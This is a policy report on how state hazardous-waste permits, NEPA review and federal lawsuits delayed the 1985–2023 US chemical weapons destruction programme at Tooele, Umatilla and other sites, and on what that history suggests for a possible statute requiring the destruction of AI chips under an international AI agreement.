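# Environmental permits and lawsuits in the destruction of US chemical weapons, and what they imply for a law requiring the destruction of AI chips

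## The 1985 destruction mandate and the proposal to destroy AI chips

Between 1990 and 2023 the United States destroyed its entire stockpile of chemical weapons, about 31,500 tons of nerve and mustard agent. Congress had ordered the work in 1985 and allowed just under nine years for it, but the work took nearly 38 years from the date of the order. State environmental agencies, local opponents and judges all had some influence on how and when the destruction went ahead.

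A small number of researchers who fear what advanced AI could do have since proposed that governments destroy AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. No US law requires this. If Congress enacted a chip destruction statute, meaning a law that carries out an international agreement by requiring owners to destroy such chips, it would have to decide whether ordinary environmental rules apply to the work. In the chemical weapons programme, which was long and is well documented, Congress set a date for destruction and left those rules in place.

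### The stockpile

Nerve agents such as sarin and VX disable an enzyme that the body needs to relax its muscles, and a very small dose can stop a person breathing. Mustard agent blisters the skin, eyes and lungs. The Army stored both in steel bulk containers and in munitions such as rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. *A Reasoned Response to NIMBY Opposition to Incineration of Chemical Weapon Stockpiles* (Bobrick, 1993), a thesis for the Army's law school, lists the eight mainland sites where the Army then planned to burn these agents: Aberdeen in Maryland, Anniston in Alabama, Blue Grass in Kentucky, Newport in Indiana, Pine Bluff in Arkansas, Pueblo in Colorado, Tooele in Utah and Umatilla in Oregon. (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard".) A ninth stock was on Johnston Atoll, a US island in the Pacific, where the Army built its first full-scale incinerator.

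American factories had stopped making these agents by the end of the 1960s, so even the newest weapons were well over a decade old when Congress acted. Casings corrode with age, and rocket propellant loses the stabiliser that keeps it from igniting by itself, but this decay was slow. At Pueblo, the Army had found 93 leaking munitions among 780,000, or roughly one in 8,400, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment v. United States of America* (Tenth Circuit, 2012).

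Congress ordered the old "unitary" weapons destroyed in 1985 partly because they were ageing, and hardly at all for the sake of disarmament. The Defense Department wanted to build a new generation of "binary" munitions, which carry two less dangerous chemicals apart and mix them into nerve agent only in flight. Bobrick reports that this wish persuaded Congress to start destroying the old stock systematically. Until 1992 the statute tied destroying the old weapons to acquiring the new ones, and the Secretary of Defense could hold back up to a tenth of the stockpile if the binary programme ran late. The treaty obligation was added later to a programme that had begun as a way to replace ageing equipment.

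### What Congress ordered

The destruction mandate is Section 1412 of Public Law 99-145, the defence authorisation act for 1986, and is now section 1521 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It originally gave the Secretary of Defense until 30 September 1994 to destroy the lethal chemical agents and munitions that existed on 8 November 1985. If the United States ratified a treaty banning such weapons, the treaty's deadline would replace that date.

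Besides setting the date, Congress set conditions on how the weapons were to be destroyed. The U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* (1994), which prints the section as it stood in January 1995, required "maximum protection" for the environment, for people living nearby and elsewhere, and for the workers who destroyed the weapons. It also required "adequate and safe facilities designed solely for the destruction" of the weapons. The Army could use these plants for nothing else, and had to clean and dismantle them afterwards. The programme therefore had to build its own plants and could not send its munitions to an existing commercial incinerator.

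Congress did not say whether the deadline or the duty of maximum protection took priority, and much of the later dispute arose from that omission. Officials could cite the same section to justify slowing the work down for safety or speeding it up.

The mandate also included a fairly loose definition of "destruction". It covered demolishing the weapons "by incineration or by any other means", or dismantling them so that they were useless for military purposes and harmless to people in normal circumstances. The Army favoured incineration, but the definition did not require it.

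Another provision of the same text, unrelated to environmental permits, barred the Army from beginning to test equipment at any other new plant until it had shown at Johnston Atoll that the process worked on live agent. The Defense Department had scheduled that demonstration for completion by the end of 1990.

### The environmental laws that stayed in force

The mandate does not appear to be a statutory waiver, a provision by which Congress suspends other laws for the sake of a project, although the opening phrase of its 1995 text, "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", could be mistaken for one if read alone. In 1991 Congress added money to help state and local governments process the "permits and licenses necessary for the construction and operation" of the plants, which makes little sense if the plants needed none. The section's clause on dismantling the plants also referred to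 "applicable laws and regulations". Bobrick, an Army lawyer writing while the opening phrase was still in the statute, assumed that the environmental statutes applied.

Congress rewrote the section in 2011 and dropped the phrase. The current version in the U.S. Code, *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions*, explicitly bars the Secretary from starting to destroy munitions at a site until the support measures required by the site's hazardous-waste and air permits are in place, "as approved by the appropriate State regulatory agencies".

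Three federal statutes did most of the work.

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) governs hazardous waste from production to final disposal, and anyone who treats, stores or disposes of it needs a permit. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the act, but a state can apply to run its own programme in the EPA's place if that programme is equivalent to the federal one and the state enforces it adequately. Colorado, for instance, took over in 1984. States may write stricter rules than the federal ones. In practice, a state agency decided whether a chemical weapons plant got its hazardous-waste permit.

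The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. When the effects may be significant, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement and consider alternatives. NEPA does not forbid harmful projects, but opponents can sue over a missing or inadequate study, and a court can halt the project until the agency completes an adequate one.

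The Clean Air Act limits air pollution from factories, power stations and other sources, mostly through permits that states issue under federal standards. It clearly covers an incinerator with a smokestack.

A state normally cannot regulate or sue the federal government without its consent. Congress can give that consent by waiving sovereign immunity, and it did so in RCRA, which requires federal agencies to follow an authorised state's hazardous-waste rules to the same extent as anyone else. Congress strengthened the waiver in 1992, which gave states more power over the Army.

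The other doctrine is preemption, the rule that a state law gives way where it conflicts with federal law. The Tenth Circuit distinguished three kinds. Congress can expressly override state law, it can occupy a whole field of regulation, or the state law can conflict with the federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Even if a waiver of sovereign immunity lets a state regulate the Army in general, federal law may still preempt a particular state rule.

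In 1993 Bobrick thought the waivers were broad enough to "quash any good faith argument for federal preemption". But in 2012 the Tenth Circuit held that the destruction mandate preempted a Colorado ban on storing hazardous waste, as applied to the weapons at Pueblo. The court based its decision on how closely Congress had managed the programme by then.

### How the mandate changed

According to the federal government's count in the Pueblo case, Congress had amended Section 1412 at least fourteen times and moved the deadline at least six times.

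Some of the changes formally took account of local people and their doubts about incineration. In 1992 Congress created citizens' advisory commissions. The state's governor appointed the nine members of each commission, seven of them from within fifty miles of a storage site. The same act required the Army to use another technology instead of incineration at sites with small stocks if that technology was "significantly safer", cost no more and could meet the deadline.

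The original mandate had asked for a plan comparing destruction on site with destruction at regional centres or a single national site. In 1994 Congress forbade the Secretary to transport any stockpile munition out of the state where it was on 5 October 1994. The Army had already been planning plants at all eight mainland depots, but now it could not switch to regional or national sites. If one state's regulators or courts held up a plant, the Army could not send the weapons to a plant in another state.

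In 1996 Congress directed the Defense Department to explore alternatives to incineration. The main one was neutralisation, which destroys the agent by reacting it with water or another liquid. In 2002 the department chose it for Pueblo, followed by biotreatment, in which microbes break down the leftover liquid. Kentucky's Blue Grass depot also ended up using neutralisation. A programme office independent of the Army's main effort ran both sites.

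In April 1997, the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the possession of these weapons and requires members to destroy any they hold. The destruction deadline, which Congress had been able to change at will, became an obligation to other governments.

| Year | Deadline | Where the date came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30 September 1994 | Section 1412 as first enacted |
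| 1988 | 30 April 1997 | Amendment by Congress |
| 1991 | 31 July 1999 | Amendment by Congress |
| 1992 | 31 December 2004 | Amendment by Congress |
| 1997 | 29 April 2007 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 2006 | 29 April 2012 | Five-year extension under the Convention |
| 2011 | Treaty date, but no later than 31 December 2017 | Section 1412 as Congress rewrote it |
| 2015 | Treaty date, but no later than 31 December 2023 | Amendment by Congress |

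By the end of 1992, Congress had already postponed the deadline by more than ten years. The first full-scale plant on the mainland, at Tooele, did not start burning weapons until 1996, so the early extensions were not caused by a court order stopping a working mainland incinerator. Estimating how much of the total delay came from permits and lawsuits is harder and requires the site histories.

The United States did not meet the treaty date either. In 2006, it asked for and received its one extension, to 2012, but the Secretary of Defense told Congress that same year that the country would miss the extended date too. To speed up destruction, Congress let contractors earn up to $110 million for finishing it early and up to $55 million for closing a plant early, though the U.S. Code makes those payments subject to the same duty of maximum protection. The Blue Grass plant destroyed the last munition,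 a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023, less than six months before the final deadline.

### Who proposes destroying AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres that are hard to hide. The chips can be counted, unlike software, which leaks and can be copied for free. An agreement to slow AI development can therefore work by controlling the chips, and proposals to destroy them differ mainly in how early they resort to destruction.

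The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and put every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices) into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Companies would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is, under inspection, and keep running existing models.

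Destruction is a minor part of this scheme. Broken, surplus or retired chips count as working ones until an international technical body has certified their destruction. Nobody may destroy them without supervision, or salvage or resell their parts without permission. MIRI's *Summary* adds that a country found in violation might have to give up AI hardware. The scheme would gather the chips in known places partly so that other countries could put them out of action by force if a government persisted in breaking the agreement. The 2025 report describes this as disabling the chips, but a version of the same passage on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on the same danger, describes it as destroying them.

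Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan that would eliminate AI chips and their supply chain. They concede that if the chips remain, a country that leaves the agreement can quickly start building dangerous AI, whereas under the stricter plan it might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder plan because it keeps today's AI services available and seemed to them politically more realistic, and they trust inspection to offset the added risk. They also say that the political will for even the milder plan does not exist yet.

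Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested a much simpler arrangement in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some agreed level of capability. He does not claim that this is better than a well-run comprehensive agreement, which would leave the chips free for safety research and ordinary business. Its attraction is that checking that a chip has been shredded is much easier than checking what a running chip is computing.

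The difficulty is then counting the chips. Greenblatt thinks that intelligence agencies could estimate the other side's total to within about 5 percent. If two countries agree to destroy 90 percent of their chips, but 5 percent of one country's stock escapes the count, that country keeps about 15 percent instead of 10, or about half more than the agreement intended. A small counting error matters more when the agreed cut is deeper. Another objection is that old chips, unlike surplus warheads, still have useful civilian applications, so destroying them has an economic cost.

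David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants to eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who hand in stray chips, perhaps well above the market price. Part of his argument is that if chips stay plentiful while dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, he expects governments to drift towards mass surveillance to control it. He thinks removing the hardware would require far less surveillance of ordinary people. His plan would also involve the largest industrial demolition of the three, and chip factories hold acids, solvents and toxic gases that data centres do not.

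A fourth scheme, Plan A, uses destruction only as a threat. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China put its own in Canada, so that each country could easily reach the other's and destroy them if it caught the other cheating. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique, Forethought doubts that a government would go through with the destruction, since the economic loss would be certain and immediate, and warns that a delay of even a few days could make the plan fail.

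These schemes would place very different demands on US environmental law. Under MIRI's draft, supervised disposal of retired chips could run for years, slowly enough for permitted facilities to handle. Greenblatt's cut would come as one large batch, at a time nobody can schedule in advance, and Krueger's proposal would add the factories. US state permits would not apply to data centres in Mongolia. People who ask whether environmental rules would delay the destruction of AI chips mostly have the large domestic batch in mind, and the chemical weapons record is most relevant to that case.

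### Why the chemical weapons record is the natural comparison

In both cases, Congress orders the physical destruction of a whole class of existing objects on US soil by a set date, while other governments watch to see that it happens. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. They point to its declared and inspected production facilities, most of which have since been destroyed, and to the 1998 act by which Congress applied the treaty's rules to private American firms. The lessons they draw are mostly international and concern declarations, inspections, and proof of destruction. Within the US, chemical weapons destruction also faced state permit requirements and lawsuits. A chip destruction statute would probably meet similar trouble, which treaty drafters do not usually plan for.

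The comparison is limited because the Army owned the chemical weapons, the depots that held them and the plants that destroyed them, while private companies own most AI chips. The Army needed nobody's consent to give up its property and owed nobody payment for it. A company would have a claim under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. MIRI's drafters already name that clause as a possible route for gathering chips into monitored sites. At the 2025 H100 price they give, the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be worth about $3 billion.

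How state waste law applies also depends on who owns the chips. States could regulate the Army's waste only because Congress had waived sovereign immunity. Companies have no such immunity, so if Congress ordered owners to destroy their own chips, state waste law would apply to them without a waiver. If the government bought or seized the chips and destroyed them itself, it would be in roughly the same legal position as the Army.

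## How state hazardous-waste permits governed the start of destruction

The Army could not build a chemical weapons incinerator on the mainland until a state agency had given it a hazardous-waste permit, and it could not burn agent there until the same agency had approved a series of tests. States had this power because RCRA waives the federal government's sovereign immunity. Johnston Atoll belongs to no state, so the federal EPA issued the permit there in August 1985, a few months before Congress mandated the weapons' destruction.

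States also had some control over what counted as hazardous waste. Utah mostly copied the EPA's definitions but added sarin, VX and mustard agent, which the EPA did not regulate as wastes. The Utah Solid and Hazardous Waste Control Board explains this in its *Brief of Respondent, Sierra Club v. Utah Solid and Hazardous Waste* (1997), filed to defend the Tooele permit in court. Bobrick notes that Army policy already required depots to handle chemical agents under RCRA's rules where those applied. From 1992, a state could fine the Army for breaking those rules.

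### The permit sequence at Tooele

Tooele, in the Utah desert, held more than two-fifths of the stockpile and was the first mainland site to go through the whole process.

A RCRA application has two parts. Part A is a short form that names the owner and operator and lists the wastes and what the plant will do with them. Part B contains engineering drawings, a waste analysis, staff training plans, and plans for emergencies and for closing the plant. The Tooele documents filled 14 binders. The state agency first checks whether the application is complete and asks for whatever is missing, so an applicant who keeps changing the design can stay at this stage for years. The Army sent out draft applications for its plants in 1986, filed the final one for Tooele in September 1988, and received the permit in June 1989.

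After receiving an application, the agency publishes either a draft permit or a notice that it intends to refuse one. The public then has 45 days to comment, and anyone concerned can ask for a hearing. The agency answers the comments and makes its decision. Because the Army could not build without a permit, the agency could stop a project by refusing one or by not deciding.

In Utah, the Executive Secretary, who ran the state's hazardous-waste division, made the permit decision. The Executive Secretary worked under a board of thirteen, with seats for local government, industry and the public, including at least one for an environmental organisation. Opponents could appeal a permit decision to this board, which heard the dispute afresh, and then to the Utah Court of Appeals. The Sierra Club and two other groups appealed to the board, which heard the case over four days in March and April 1997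 and upheld the permit. The groups then went to court. The plant had by then been burning nerve agent for months, so the appeal did not in itself stop the work.

The Clean Air Act required separate approval. The Army filed its notice for Tooele in December 1988 and received the air permit in August 1989, two months after the hazardous-waste permit. Practice varied by state. Maryland, for example, exempted a hazardous-waste incinerator from the air construction permit if its owner had applied for a RCRA permit. The rockets needed another federal permit because their shipping and firing tubes contained PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals that the EPA regulates under a separate statute.

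These approvals allowed the Army to build the plant. It announced the $138 million project at the start of September 1989, according to *The Nation* (1989) in the Los Angeles Times. Construction ended in July 1993, according to the Michael O. Leavitt Center for Politics & Public Service, a Utah university centre named after the state's governor at the time. The operators then began "systemisation", running the equipment without live agent to find out whether it worked. The plant destroyed its first weapon three years later.

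### The trial burns

A hazardous-waste incinerator has to prove itself in a trial burn before full operation. Utah's rules let the Executive Secretary approve one only if it was likely to show whether the furnace met its standards and would not itself create an imminent hazard. At Tooele the state first required burns with surrogates, industrial chemicals that stand in for the agent. The main measure was destruction and removal efficiency, the share of a compound that enters the furnace and does not leave through the stack:

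efficiency = (amount fed in − amount leaving the stack) ÷ amount fed in × 100%

Utah required 99.9999 percent destruction of the surrogate chemicals and at least 99.99 percent destruction of real agent in the later burns. The Johnston Atoll plant burned sarin at 750 pounds an hour in its tests. At that rate, about a third of a gram of sarin would escape each hour with 99.9999 percent destruction, and about 34 grams with 99.99 percent.

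The first liquid incinerator at Tooele passed its surrogate test in the summer of 1995. The National Research Council's *Review of Systemization of the Tooele Chemical Agent Disposal Facility* (1996) reports that it destroyed or removed more than 99.9999% of both test chemicals in all three analysed runs. Dust emissions were less than one-eightieth of the limit. The Army made four runs in case one went wrong, but the test director had to choose three for analysis before anyone had seen results, so the Army could not discard a bad one. The furnace for rockets and explosives passed its surrogate test that autumn. The other three furnaces were to be tested when the Army needed them.

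Utah also commissioned a health risk assessment, which no rule required. It used several deliberately worst-case assumptions, such as that the plant would run for thirty years, when the Army planned on about seven. The estimated cancer risks were still within the EPA's guidance.

The state approved the agent trial burn plans for the two tested furnaces in June 1996. The Army delayed the start while a federal court considered a request to block it, and the plant began destroying sarin rockets that August, according to the Defense Department's announcement, *Tooele Chemical Agent Facility Starts Disposals* (1996).

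Even then the plant was not in full operation. During shakedown, the first period of burning real waste, the operators adjust the furnace and prepare for the agent trial burn, whose results help the regulator set the final operating limits. The operators shut down three times in this period, twice because traces of agent had reached places where they should not have been and once because decontamination fluid had leaked through hairline cracks in a floor. In January 1997 a subcontractor's employee recorded a false temperature during a trial burn. A state inspector and the plant's contractor caught it the same day and threw out the data from that run.

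The Utah Solid and Hazardous Waste Control Board found that none of the leaks had harmed anyone and that the Army had dealt with them properly. Its staff could monitor the plant closely because they had an office there, inspected it almost daily and received live data in Salt Lake City. But the board was also defending its own Executive Secretary's decisions. The challengers drew the opposite conclusion from the same incidents.

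### Changing an approved plant

A RCRA permit covers specific activities at a specific plant, so a new munition, furnace part or operator can require a permit modification. Federal rules sort modifications into three classes, from routine changes in Class 1 to substantial ones in Class 3, which must go through much of the original permitting procedure again, including public notice and comment.

This mattered a great deal because the programme was still learning how to build its plants. Each fix at Johnston Atoll changed the design that the mainland permit applications relied on, so the Army had to revise the applications. In Oregon, the Army applied before choosing a company to run the Umatilla plant, so the company would later have to sign the application and go through a Class 3 permit modification. In early 2004, when the plant was already running test burns with surrogate chemicals,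 the state commission still had to rule on a change to the point at which the air limits applied.

Utah's permit required the Tooele plant to run at half capacity for six months each time it switched to a new agent, while state officials studied the test data. Army officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that they expected other states to copy the condition. Because the condition slowed a plant that was already operating, an estimate of the time needed to obtain a permit would not include this delay.

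The cost of modifying a permit could also deter the Army. GAO wanted the Johnston Atoll plant tested around the clock because the Army planned to run the later plants that way. The Defense Department replied that this was not economically feasible because it would require modifying the environmental permits. The Army therefore skipped a test that could have exposed problems before it built more plants.

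### What the states added

States could go beyond the federal rules, and several did so by writing laws aimed at chemical weapons. Kentucky's was the toughest. As Bobrick describes the 1992 text, an applicant had to show that its technology was "fully proven" in a working plant of comparable size, layout and speed. The plant had to destroy 99.9999 percent of the agent under all conditions, including malfunctions and unplanned shutdowns, and monitoring data had to show no emissions that posed any risk to health. Another Kentucky statute barred the state from issuing a permit for a hazardous-waste incinerator if the local governing body disapproved.

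If every state applied the first requirement and demanded proof from a comparable full-scale plant, nobody could build the first one. The Army could avoid this problem because it was building a full-scale plant on Johnston Atoll under an EPA permit, but Kentucky could then reasonably wait until that plant worked. Congress had set a similar condition by requiring that Johnston Atoll come first. The demand for zero health risk was harder to defend. No test can show that emissions pose no risk, so an agency that read the words literally could have refused any incinerator.

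Indiana's law named six chemical agents and had similar requirements for 99.9999 percent destruction and for monitoring. A Maryland bill that had passed one house by March 1993 went further. It would have required the state to find "clear and convincing evidence" that no reasonable alternative existed, and it would have limited permits to six months. Colorado's legislature voted that spring to stop exempting treaty-driven weapons destruction from the state's incinerator siting law.

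Kentucky's statute, as published on FindLaw, now also accepts a technology that has proved effective in the federal disposal programmes. It cites the 1996 appropriations law that funded the search for alternatives to incineration. The change made it easier to permit neutralisation at Blue Grass, where no earlier plant of the same kind and size existed.

State law required Oregon's Environmental Quality Commission to make a set of findings before it could issue the Umatilla permit. The commission took public comments on those findings, the draft hazardous-waste and air permits, and a risk assessment. It extended the comment period, which closed in November 1996. In February 1997 it granted the permit and published its responses to the comments (Oregon Environmental Quality Commission, 1997). Opponents then appealed in the state courts.

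Waste fees seem to have been a minor matter. Utah charged one to commercial plants that mostly took in other people's hazardous waste, but the state's lawyers argued that Tooele, where the Army destroyed its own waste, was not commercial. The Army's payments to states were mostly for reviewing permits.

Preparing for accidents cost much more. RCRA permits require an emergency plan for the plant, and the Army also paid for sirens, protective equipment and exercises in the surrounding communities. The Army's estimate for this work rose from $114 million in 1988 to $337 million in 1991. Emergency readiness was also one of four grounds on which opponents challenged the permit in the Utah case, but the board found that Tooele met the requirements.

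### Buying ahead of the permits

Permits took longer than the Army planned. In 1988 it assumed each state would need about 16 months, and after its experience with Utah it raised the estimate to 24, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1991). Utah was the state most willing to help. High Country News' *Bombs go up in smoke in a rural utah county* says the state was eager for the jobs and for an end to the stockpile, and gave the project a "fast track".

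A late permit costs more if the Army has already hired a builder or ordered furnaces, because the contractor may sit idle and the equipment may no longer match what the state approves. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (May 1990) therefore recommended that the Army not seek construction bids or order equipment for the remaining plants until it had realistic permit dates. The Defense Department agreed and promised to commit no money until its schedule matched the expected permit dates.

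In 1992, the Army was still requesting money before it had the permits. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1992), published in May, found that two environmental permits were running late and that Congress could defer $9.1 million requested for equipment at one plant. That was only about 1.4 percent of the $646.7 million the Army wanted for the year. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1992), testimony given a month later, said that construction and equipment money for two sites could be deferred.

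The testimony also described two cases in which the Army began work before asking for public comment. At Johnston Atoll it started burning munitions under a temporary authorisation, and at Anniston it started preliminary construction under a special one. These authorisations saved time but gave residents reason to suspect that the Army would treat their comments as a formality. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (January 1993) recommended that the Army request such authorisations early enough for full public review. GAO later recorded the recommendation as not implemented. The department had replied that it had done what it could to stress the programme's importance and that the states set the final priorities.

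Understaffed state offices caused some of the delay. Utah took until May 1991 to permit a research project on cryofracture, which freezes munitions and crushes them before burning, although the Army had expected the permit in September 1990. The state said it lacked the people to work faster. In 1990 GAO had advised the Army not to pay for more state reviewers unless doing so would speed up permitting enough to meet the 1997 deadline and would neither compromise the reviewers' independence nor appear to. Congress authorised such payments in 1991. By April 1993 no further state had issued a permit for a stockpile plant.

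### Permit and start dates by site

The planned dates below come from the Army's April 1990 schedule, the earliest site-by-site schedule that Bobrick reprints. It explicitly excluded delays from major failures or lawsuits.

| Site | Application | Hazardous-waste permit | Planned start (as of April 1990) | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston Atoll | Before August 1985 | August 1985, from the EPA | May 1990 | June 1990 |
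| Tooele, Utah | Draft 1986, final September 1988 | June 1989 | October 1993 | August 1996 |
| Anniston, Alabama | Draft 1986 | None by April 1993 | June 1995 | 2003 |
| Umatilla, Oregon | Draft 1986 | February 1997 | March 1996 | 2004 |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | Draft 1986 | None by April 1993 | March 1996 | 2005 |
| Aberdeen, Maryland | Draft 1986 | None by April 1993 | September 1996 | 2003 |
| Newport, Indiana | Draft 1986 | None by April 1993 | September 1996 | 2005 |
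| Pueblo, Colorado | Draft 1986 | None by April 1993 | March 1997 | 2015 |
| Blue Grass, Kentucky | Draft 1986 | None by April 1993 | March 1997 | 2019 |

Permits explain only part of the gaps between planned and actual starts. Aberdeen, Newport, Pueblo and Blue Grass ended up using neutralisation, so their 1986 drafts were for plants that the Army never built. At Tooele, Utah took nine months to act on the final application, construction took nearly four years, and another three years passed before the plant destroyed its first rocket. The permit system accounts for part of those last three years, because the state required the surrogate burns, but the plant also had to wait for results and design changes from Johnston Atoll.

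State permitting went smoothly for a second, smaller plant at Pine Bluff. Arkansas permitted it to destroy the Army's stock of BZ, a drug meant to incapacitate soldiers. The plant destroyed the munitions and bulk agent between May 1988 and January 1990 while meeting federal and state requirements. It probably helped that BZ was far less frightening than sarin.

### Local veto or reasonable caution

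Bobrick regarded the state laws and the stalled applications as a local veto on national policy. Congress had ordered the destruction, the country had just signed a treaty that would require it, and the scientists advising the Army had endorsed incineration. He argued that a state that disagreed was trying to force a different programme on the country "through manipulation of a permitting procedure". He imagined an American ambassador in 2004 telling Russia and Iraq that the United States needed five more years because the RCRA permits had not arrived. The United States did ask for more time in 2006.

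He drafted a statute that would have moved the final decision on hazardous-waste and air permits for these plants from the states to the EPA. States could still help write the permits and inspect the plants, and any permit they had already issued would remain valid, which gave them a reason to act first. He thought the draft was more realistic than the exemption the President could already grant. A lawyer for the Senate Armed Services Committee told him that the statute could not pass and that she would advise against it anyway.

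Bobrick's own chronology weakens the charge of a veto. He complains that permit applications had languished for more than six years, but Kentucky had paused its review in 1987 to wait for the Army's national environmental impact statement, and Maryland would not start its review without a statement for Aberdeen itself. The Army published the national statement in January 1988, but five years later it still had not completed the site statements for Aberdeen, Newport and Blue Grass, the three places where opposition was strongest. Bobrick also concedes that the trouble with permits so far "has not been with the public, but rather with dilatory reviews".

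Even with permits, the Army could not have built most of these plants promptly. In late 1992, Congress removed the procurement money for those three sites and froze it for Anniston, Umatilla and Pine Bluff until the Johnston Atoll tests succeeded.

Those tests gave the states a better reason for caution than Bobrick allows. In the first phase the plant destroyed about 7,500 rockets of a planned total of nearly 10,000, although the Army had doubled the time available. In its best month it destroyed 13 an hour, against a goal of 24. Molten aluminium jammed a conveyor, furnace bolts stretched and broke, and salt and rust blocked the pollution controls. Worries about defective welds then closed the plant for several months. GAO attributed much of the programme's delay to such start-up problems and also listed permits as a cause. Stephen Conver, an Assistant Secretary of the Army, told Congress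 in 1992 that schedule pressure had led the Army to start the Utah plant before it had fixed the first one.

The Army's safety case also had gaps. GAO's *Department of the Army's Chemical Munitions Disposal Program* (1987) found that the hazard analysis behind the draft national statement had calculated accident probabilities for only one weapon, the M55 rocket. People in Kentucky also remembered that in 1979 a cloud from the Blue Grass depot had sent some of them to doctors with burning eyes and trouble breathing. The Army first denied responsibility, then admitted it had burned old smoke pots unsafely.

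None of this showed that incineration was dangerous. The Johnston Atoll plant was slow and broke down often, but it met the EPA's emission standards, and its furnace destroyed 99.9999% of PCBs. Storing the weapons also carried risks. A contractor's study for the Army, finished in December 1996, estimated that about seven years of operations at Tooele carried the same total risk of accidental deaths as 34 days of continued storage. On that estimate, a year's delay exposed people nearby to roughly ten times the accident risk of the whole disposal campaign. The study counted sudden releases of agent but not long-term illness from emissions, which worried many opponents more. It also came too late to inform the states' choices in the early 1990s. But if it is even roughly right, a state that held back a plant that was ready to run made its residents less safe. No mainland plant was ready in 1993,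 and a state could do more good then by insisting that the Army fix the first plant before copying it.

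## Federal lawsuits over Tooele, Anniston and Newport

Opponents who lost before a state permit board, or did not trust it, could sue the Army in federal court. From 1996 they did so several times, mostly through the Chemical Weapons Working Group, a Kentucky-based organisation that followed the programme nationwide. No judge in these cases ordered a plant to stop. But the Army twice held off burning while it waited for a ruling, and those are the only delays in destruction that the suits clearly caused.

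### The test for a preliminary injunction

A full lawsuit can take years, so opponents who want to keep a plant from starting ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the activity until the court decides the case. In *Chemical Weapons v. US Dept. of Army* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah required the plaintiffs to show a substantial probability that they would win, that they would suffer irreparable injury without the injunction, that this injury outweighed the damage an injunction would do to the other side, and that stopping the work would not be against the public interest. Plaintiffs with a very strong case on harm could meet a lower standard on their chance of winning if they raised serious and difficult legal questions. In an emergency, they could ask for a temporary restraining order, which stops the activity for a few days until a judge can hear evidence.

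Most of the claims rested on NEPA. The plaintiffs argued that the Army's 1988 national environmental impact statement and the later statements for each site were out of date. Federal rules require an agency to supplement a statement if it changes the project substantially or if significant new information appears. But in 1989 the Supreme Court had ruled that judges should accept the agency's decision on whether to do so unless it was "arbitrary or capricious". The Court also let agencies rely on their own qualified experts when specialists disagreed, so plaintiffs could lose even if their scientists made as strong a case as the Army's.

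NEPA suits could stop Army projects. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blocks Army Plan to Construct Chemical Testing Laboratory in Utah* reports that in 1985 a federal judge permanently barred the Army from building a laboratory for aerosol toxins at Dugway, also in Utah, because its environmental study was "clearly inadequate". The Army had not yet built that laboratory, whereas at Tooele it had finished the incinerator almost three years before anyone sued in federal court and could show the judge thousands of pages of environmental review.

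### Tooele before the burning

The Chemical Weapons Working Group, the Sierra Club and a Vietnam veterans' foundation sued on 10 May 1996 and asked for an injunction on 12 June. When the Army got its last permits, the groups also asked for a restraining order, and the Army agreed not to burn any agent until Judge Tena Campbell had ruled. She heard evidence for nine days in late July and early August.

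The plaintiffs weakened their case by suing after the plant was built. The irreparable harm in a NEPA case is usually the construction, because damage such as clearing a forest can't be undone. These plaintiffs had to rely instead on the health risks of operating the plant, and Judge Campbell regarded operation as a daily decision that the Army could reverse if it lost at trial.

Nobody disputed that the furnaces would release some dioxins, toxic by-products of combustion. The plaintiffs relied on a 1994 EPA draft still under review and on a federal "reference dose" of one picogram (a trillionth of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day. Campbell pointed out that scientists had set this dose by dividing the lowest amount that harmed animals by 1,000. People in most industrial areas already took in more than the reference dose. The dose might mark a safe level, but exceeding it did not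 show that anyone would fall ill.

The plaintiffs had a better point about Utah's health risk assessment. An unpublished draft had included a breast-feeding infant, for whom the dioxin risk is particularly high, and a subsistence farmer. The final version dropped the infant and replaced the farmer with three others modelled on a survey of the area. The Army's experts then calculated the risk to infants and put it at or below the level the EPA accepted. Campbell agreed that the state's assumptions might understate the danger to some hypothetical person, but the plaintiffs had not identified an actual person at risk. Her reasoning was slightly circular, because she rejected the risk as speculative when the plaintiffs were suing for the kind of study that might have made it less so. Still, the test required probable harm in the year or so before trial, and the plaintiffs had little evidence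 of that.

They also cited the record of the Johnston Atoll prototype. Their main witness, former Army safety manager Steve Jones, listed faults there that he said the Army had carried over to Tooele. Much of this was second-hand, including his account of an explosion caused by worn firebricks, which an Army quality-assurance official testified had never happened. The Army admitted that over six years, while the plant destroyed more than two million pounds of agent, there had been three releases of live agent into the air and one slight injury to a worker. Campbell reasoned that the purpose of a prototype is to expose faults, so faults that the Army had found and corrected were not significant new information.

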